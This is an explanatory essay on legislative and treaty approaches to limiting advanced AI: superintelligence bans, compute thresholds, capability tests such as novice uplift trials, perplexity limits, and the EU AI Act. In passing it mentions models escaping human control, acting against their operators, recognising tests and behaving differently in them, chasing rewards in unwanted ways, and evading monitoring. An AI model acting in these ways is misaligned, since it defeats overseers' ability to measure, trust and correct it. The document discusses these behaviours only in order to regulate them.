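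The capacity to deceive humans is an even broader criterion. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, partly by bluffing. It could only play poker, but it certainly had the capacity to deceive humans. Arguably, so does any chatbot that can play a liar in a story. A court might avoid absurd results by requiring that the trait could actually lead to superintelligence in the system at hand. That reading would exempt Pluribus, but each case would again depend on the difficult question of what "superintelligence" means.

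By contrast, an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, "all of the characteristics" it lists. Broadly, a system would have to work by itself for long periods toward open-ended goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and be potentially able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A poker program has none of these characteristics. Astra might well have the first two, but whether it has the third is open to dispute. The bill also attaches milder consequences to superintelligence, since its main purpose is to set up a federal testing program.

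The number of traits a law requires can matter as much as which traits it lists. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered certain semiautomatic rifles only if they had at least two features from a list that included folding stocks and bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed features and kept selling otherwise similar rifles. New York's 2013 law required only one feature. If a ban on superintelligence covered only systems with every listed trait, a developer could evade it by disabling one of them. Covering systems with any of the traits would make the ban much harder to evade, but it would also prohibit far more.

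The breadth of the precursor list, which critics treat as a drafting mistake, may be partly deliberate. Sanders has compared the race for more powerful AI to driving toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". Someone who holds that view may be content for the law to cover models already in use. But Casar has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs from AI and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The precursor ban would cover a medical research model that sped up work on AI, or that could help someone design a pathogen, however much good the model did.

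### A pause without a date

The pause on advanced AI would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the threshold is well below the current frontier. This trigger is by far the easiest of the four to apply, although training compute is only a rough measure of what a system can do.

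It is less clear when the pause would end. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and publishing lax rules. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

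It is unclear what a chartered company could build. The charter would let it train a large model, but the precursor ban would still forbid a model that could deceive people, speed up AI research or help design weapons. Leading models acquire such abilities as they improve at reasoning, programming and science. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the sponsors seem to expect developers to remove these abilities and keep the rest. If developers could do that reliably, the bill would leave room for very capable models. At present they mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place.

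### Whether better wording would help

In November 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, debated Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Ball objected that any statutory definition of superintelligence would ban systems that people want.

There is good reason to expect this, because a ban that took effect only once a system could outwit everybody would come too late. The legislature therefore has to set the threshold below the capabilities it fears. Useful systems also exceed that lower threshold, often because of the same abilities that make a system dangerous. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal shut it down. The two definitions from September 2026 fit Ball's prediction. The sponsors made the comparison with humans more demanding, but the list of precursors still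 covers systems that millions of people use.

Treaties have successfully banned other dual-use things based on their purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids holding germs in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a deadly virus. This approach would be hard to apply to superintelligence. The convention is based on the assumption that a virus has no goals of its own, so its owner's intentions matter most. People who want to ban superintelligence fear that a system could do harm even if its owner meant well.

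Ball's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost every law bans something that somebody wants, and the definition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would spare far more systems than the Sanders and Casar list. The case for a definition depends on how much society would lose by giving up the useful systems it covers, compared with the danger it avoids. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% could reasonably accept a crude definition and the loss of some valuable medicines, but someone who puts it at one in a million could not. Much of the dispute over wording is therefore about the size of the risk. Tegmark would write the risk itself into the law by requiring developers to meet safety standards before release.

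### The politics of a national ban

According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because they worry that developers elsewhere would carry on. That same week, President Trump described AI as a race and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Part of the sponsors' answer is a requirement in the bill that the new department work with the State Department toward agreements banning superintelligence abroad. Casar also rejected the main alternative, voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry".

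In their press release, the sponsors also quote OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" and Anthropic's to "pause the scaling" of new models if the technology advanced faster than the safeguards, and argue that neither company has taken meaningful steps to honor its pledge. This is a fair argument for binding law of some kind, but it does not support these particular definitions, because the companies tied their promises to the adequacy of safeguards and not to whether a model outperforms humans at most tasks.

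Some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Others who share the worry have not backed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

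Cappelletti judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They may try a narrower bill first. Reason reports that in November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. The existing bill mentions that term once and does not define it. Drafters of a narrower bill would have to settle one difficult question instead of six: how much of the research an AI must do before the process counts as recursive self-improvement.

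In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, is behind a similar bill to ban superintelligence, which Perrigo discusses alongside the American one in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament signed a letter on the subject, but the government has refused to adopt a ban. That probably rules one out for now, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and bills from individual members seldom become law without its help. A British ban would directly affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The law would also need to specify where development counts as taking place when researchers in one country train a model on computers in another.

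### Limiting the ingredients instead

A legislature can try to prevent superintelligence without having to recognize it. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill of this kind that Sanders had already introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could easily check whether a data center was being built, but companies could go on training stronger models in the data centers they already have.

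Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have drafted a much more thorough version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. It describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Inspectors would enforce limits on computing and research, so they would never have to decide whether a model fits that description.

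The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It would allow runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations if they were monitored. Owners would also have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, and open it to inspection.

The limits reinforce one another. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them running nonstop at full speed would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. In practice both would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone who kept a cluster just small enough to avoid registration could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need years to break the main limit. Cheating on a larger scale would mean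 hiding many more chips, which the treaty would require its members, led by the United States and China, to track.

A fixed limit on computing is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is much harder to define than a computing limit, because a better method for training models could come out of statistics or work on video compression, and its inventor might not know that it was useful for AI. Somebody would have to decide which lines of research lead toward superintelligence, so the treaty would still depend partly on a definition of superintelligence. Inspectors would have less to measure when judging ideas than when judging finished models, and a mistaken ban would restrict what scientists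 may study and publish.

The treaty is less strict than the Sanders and Casar bill in one respect. It is meant to stop further progress while letting people keep using current AI applications that are safe. The bill would make it a crime to possess a system with even one precursor trait, regardless of when it was built. The treaty's drafters admit that governments will not sign it soon. Each year that governments wait, developers train more models above the proposed limit, so a treaty that left those models in use would preserve a more dangerous starting point.

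## How would a rule keyed to capabilities work?

A capability rule depends on inspectors judging a finished model, which the treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would avoid by limiting chips and research. Most proposals for a capability rule name particular dangerous abilities, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on general ability instead, partly because nobody knows in advance what a more intelligent model will be able to do.

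### From a route to harm to a legal control

The drafter of a rule about a dangerous ability first describes one way AI could contribute to a serious harm. The drafter then identifies the ability AI would need to do this, designs a test for it, chooses the test result at which the law applies, and decides what a developer must do once its model reaches that result.

For a biological weapon, the route might begin with an untrained person who wants to start an epidemic. They would have to plan the project, get the materials, succeed at laboratory work that students take years to learn, and release the result. A model adds to the danger only if it supplies something the person lacks. If most amateurs would fail in the laboratory, a model that explains textbook biology changes little, and the ability worth testing is whether it can coach someone through the practical work.

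The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps, some with the model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate, an increase researchers call "uplift". The group without the model matters because novices can also learn from search engines and videos.

Someone then has to decide how much uplift is too much. A regulator could work backwards from the highest attack probability it will tolerate, or pick a round number, such as a doubling of the success rate.

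The control that a capability rule imposes can be much milder than a ban. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary safety framework, allowed a release if the model's abilities were still "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had added the required safeguards and confirmed that no more were needed. A law with this design could let the drug company from the earlier example keep its virus model if it kept the model secure.

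### A test with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a test of this kind in a real laboratory, in a randomized trial with 153 novices (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About half of them could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of constructing a virus.

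Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without it. These counts are too small to show much. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

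A statute might set its threshold at a doubling of success. The trial's best estimate is below that, but the range extends past 2, so the trial does not rule out a doubling. Whether the statute covers these models would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. It would not cover them if a regulator had to prove that a model doubles success, but it would if the developer had to prove that the model doesn't.

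A larger trial would narrow the range. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trial that size takes time and money, and the models change in the meantime. When Active Site published its results in February 2026, companies were already selling better models than the ones in the trial.

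A few months earlier, Anthropic had given volunteers an easier task, drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a technical report on the new model), the plans scored an average of 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards.

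Models of about the same age therefore looked worrying when people used them to write plans, but not much use when people had to finish an experiment. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm, so I would give it more weight as a measure of what novices could do in 2025, but it is also slower and more expensive. A statute about "helping a novice" would have to specify whether that means help with writing a plan or with finishing an experiment.

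### Which abilities are dangerous enough to list

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) builds on that promise and proposes its own list. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, offers another list and asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

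The table compares these two lists with those of three companies. Anthropic's entries come from its *Risk Report* (2026), OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| List | Main abilities or harms |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | New biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; a model acting against its operators when the stakes are high |
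| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation of people; faster AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Red Lines call | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; AI that copies itself; AI that people cannot shut down; uses such as mass surveillance |
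| Raman and colleagues | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human oversight; persuasion; deception; toxic content; discrimination; economic disruption |

All five lists include weapons that could kill large numbers of people and some form of AI escaping human control, though they differ on the signs of escape. For example, the companies watch for AI that speeds up AI research, while the Red Lines call names self-copying. The lists are also not fully independent, since Anthropic published its framework first, in September 2023, and the other two companies followed with similar designs. Still, a legislature could start a short list with weapons, hacking and automated AI research and meet little resistance from the companies' own safety teams.

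The lists differ most on gradual harms. Raman and colleagues object that company frameworks focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities and neglect harms such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. That is a fair criticism of the frameworks as accounts of everything that could go wrong, but a capability trigger is poorly suited to gradual harms. No test of a single model can show that a thousand employers will use it to reject the same applicants. Mass surveillance is similarly hard to detect by testing a model, because it depends on what a government does with fairly ordinary abilities.

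### When a model reaches the line

Company frameworks offer some evidence of how a capability trigger works in practice. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first warned that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence before giving it that rating. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the rating obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing, which is a substantial amount for a company to accept without a law requiring it.

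According to the headline, however, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its model approached the threshold. OpenAI had good reasons to revise it after a serious incident. But a company that can rewrite a rule when its model is close to the threshold can also weaken it, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has done so.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed several times. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described it as the ability to "independently conduct complex AI research tasks" that usually need human expertise. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By November 2026 the threshold was AI help that doubles the pace of AI progress. To apply that version, somebody has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody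 can observe.

Anthropic has also changed the status of its thresholds. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* explains that the February 2026 version separated the company's own commitments from recommendations that need government coordination. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes a table of capability thresholds and safeguards in its recommendations for the whole industry. Legislators can use this table as a draft, and they have a reason to write the thresholds into law if they want them to be binding.

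Anthropic also showed that a company can cross a threshold before any of its models does. On November 10, it told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the AI research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

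A statute would have to specify whether its trigger applies to models or to developers. If it applied to models, Anthropic's announcement would have no effect, but if it applied to developers, the company's duties would begin at once. For automated research, applying it to developers makes more sense because the danger lies mostly in what the company builds next. For a biological weapon, applying it to models is better because a user needs access to a particular model, not to a research program.

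### Limiting general ability

All these lists have the same weakness, because a test can only look for an ability that somebody has thought of. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes addressing this by limiting a measure of general progress called perplexity.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model practices predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text that it has not seen. Suppose the text has *N* tokens and the model gave a probability of *p*<sub>1</sub> to the first token that actually appeared, *p*<sub>2</sub> to the second, and so on. The model's loss is

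*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as a person choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, a fall in perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes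 that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes that developers commit to keeping loss above a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

This trigger has a practical advantage over a test for a dangerous ability, because a developer can track loss during training and stop before reaching the limit, whereas a trial with novices needs a finished model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is hardly enough time to design, run and check a large laboratory trial.

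### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal index:

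| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. It would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 almost alike, although 22 points separate them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages.

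Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much a limit would slow progress. It compares 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not hold, especially once a limit gives developers a strong reason to improve everything else.

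Kaplan's most serious objection rests on that reason. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The boat-racing program learned through reinforcement learning to circle for points instead of finishing the race. A limit on loss could therefore slow the growth of ability while encouraging the kind of training in which models learn to chase rewards in unwanted ways.

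Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies can change the score through choices about training and testing. Scores are hard to compare even when companies don't manipulate them. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Only the second would breach a rule against losses below 0.70. Ivanov adjusted for this difference, and a regulator could do the same.

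Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. To escape the limit, a developer would have to make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

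Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit holds. A company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still conclude that a limit on perplexity would be better than none if a reasonable third party enforced it, and that other ways of slowing development would be better still. That seems right, since the objections show that loss cannot serve as the only trigger but don't show that a regulator should ignore it. Kaplan likewise favors using several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

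### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, three days after Kaplan's reply, California legislators introduced State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which could turn such measures into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes its main provisions: caps on the share of computing that companies devote to AI research and development, minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before companies can use new models for AI research, and potentially speed limits or even absolute limits on advances in capability.

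The bill leaves much of the detail to officials. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, and independent reviewers would verify the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly changes would let the state respond to new evidence far faster than a legislature could, but would also give an emergency office great power over one of California's largest industries.

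A cap on a share of computing does not limit the total. Under a 30% cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 of them to build better models. If it bought another million, it could use 600,000. The state would have to keep lowering the cap to hold development steady, which may be one reason for the quarterly adjustments.

An absolute limit on capability requires only a measure that ranks models correctly, so that officials can tell which side of the line a model is on. A speed limit, which restricts how fast capability increases, also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal amounts of progress, as degrees do on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has this property. Loss falls by the same amount from 0.99 to 0.93 as from 0.76 to 0.70, but there is no reason to think that the two drops bring equal amounts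 of new ability or danger. Officials could still set a cautious speed limit, but they couldn't claim that it held danger to a constant rate of increase.

Some people at the companies support the bill, including Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz lists as a supporter. Its prospects also depend on the federal government. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law that would, for three years, override state rules on developing AI models, though nobody has formally introduced it.

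### How far to trust a test

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may do much more with better tools, as GPT-6 Astra did with a new harness. A model that successfully guides a novice has the ability, but a failure may mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Models also often recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

The usual reply is to add a safety margin. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough to allow for errors in estimating risks and in judging safeguards. If, as Ivanov's figures suggest, better techniques add about seven points a year to models with equally good pretraining, a regulator who retests every six months needs a margin of at least three or four points, and one who retests every two years needs about fourteen. With more frequent testing, the margin can be smaller, so the rule covers fewer harmless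 models.

Useful and dangerous skills also overlap, which is a strong objection to bans based on capability but a weaker one to controls on access. A margin makes the overlap a bigger problem because the rule then catches models earlier. The novices in Active Site's trial did best, relative to the other group, at growing cells, a routine skill in vaccine research. Banning any model able to teach that skill would deprive many honest students of help, while requiring identity checks for detailed laboratory coaching would burden them much less.

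A threshold set at a fixed score can also go out of date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines, the best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A law covering models that score at least 50% would have applied to no model at first and to several leading ones less than two years later. That threshold would be out of date if it was meant to identify unusually advanced models, but it should stay where it is if it marks a real danger, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous when many models have it.

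The same question arises when testers choose a comparison group. Raman and colleagues advise measuring increases in risk against an appropriate base case. The obvious one is whatever people can already use, but a law that uses it can miss a large increase that builds up over several models. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.4 times as successful as the previous one did, and the law applies only when a model doubles success. No model triggers the law, although after five models novices are more than five times as successful as at the start. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do without any AI.

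Developers have an interest in low scores, so it matters who runs the tests. METR, an outside evaluator, checked Anthropic's conclusions about automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review, but much of the evidence remained confidential, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. A second California bill, AB 1, would place outside evaluators inside the companies, which would help most with tests that depend on unreleased models or private records.

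Retesting helps only if someone can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model when better tools reveal a new danger. It can do neither once it has released the model for anyone to download. The margin for a downloadable model would have to cover every later improvement in tools and technique for as long as people keep copies.

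## Why do laws in force count training compute?

No legislature has solved the problems of testing, and the main laws on advanced AI mostly put them off. Whether these laws apply depends first on training compute, which a developer can calculate before it has a model to test. Questions about dangerous abilities mostly arise once the law applies.

### The arithmetic

A common estimate of training compute is

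*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

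An inspector who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by counting chips instead. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a 2020 chip, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about 19 weeks to train the model in the example. In practice it would take perhaps twice as long, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

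The formula can mislead somebody who knows only a model's published size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The formula should count only the parameters in use, because idle ones require no arithmetic. That gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, six times the threshold.

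Legislators also have to decide which computing counts as training. The EU and the American states with such laws add later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to the total from pretraining. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers and their customers may also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting every version would be a lot of work for little gain.

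### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though they don't claim that it measures danger.

Laws count training compute partly because a developer can estimate it in advance. This lets a regulator require strong security while the model is still in training, when a thief might already want to steal it.

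Compute is also hard to hide or fake. A developer might lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much weaker, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model. A company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold therefore also gives up some of the ability that worried the regulator. Cloud providers can check how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data.

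A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> about $7 million. Those figures assume cheap chip rental and exclude salaries and failed experiments, but even at those prices, few university laboratories could afford the larger run.

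The connection between compute and danger is indirect. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Each of these relationships is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and compute were related to danger only through these steps, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5. Danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well hospitals, banks and power companies can defend themselves, neither of which depends on the compute used to train it.

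Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it fully assesses the ecological risk. A regulator could also require precautions based on compute, provided that a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The compute limits in the Sanders and Casar bill and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty go well beyond this, because they stop a training run based on compute alone.

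### From compute to capability in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the sequence that Heim and Koessler recommend. Its strictest duties for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

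In practice, classification goes through several steps:

1. The provider checks whether it has a general-purpose model at all. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, which is more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.
2. If the model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or the provider expects it to, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.
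3. The provider can contest the classification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, it must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated.

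The last step puts the burden of proof on the provider, so one that offered only an inconclusive trial, like Active Site's with novices, would probably stay in the strict class.

The Commission can also act against a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data and compute. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they also include its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This criterion has little to do with ability, and a brilliant model with a handful of users might never meet it. But even a mediocre model could cause widespread trouble if it failed while 10,000 companies were using it. After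 a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and needs new reasons.

This power matters for models like DeepSeek-V3, which falls well short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the formula but which the Commission could still designate if its abilities or reach justified that. The Commission would first have to notice such a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the Commission cannot evaluate every general-purpose model and will probably rely on the compute threshold more than the word "presumption" suggests. If so, the test will often work as a compute rule, even though it is written as a capability rule.

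Another oddity of the legal test is that it depends on how a model compares with others. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that led the world in 2023 may therefore fail the test in 2026, even though it can still do everything it could before. This suits a law meant to follow the leading companies, but a provider could successfully argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even if the model can still help somebody make a weapon.

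Providers in the strict class must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must also update the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026.

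### American laws with the same line

American governments chose a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained models above that threshold to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the models from theft and share the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

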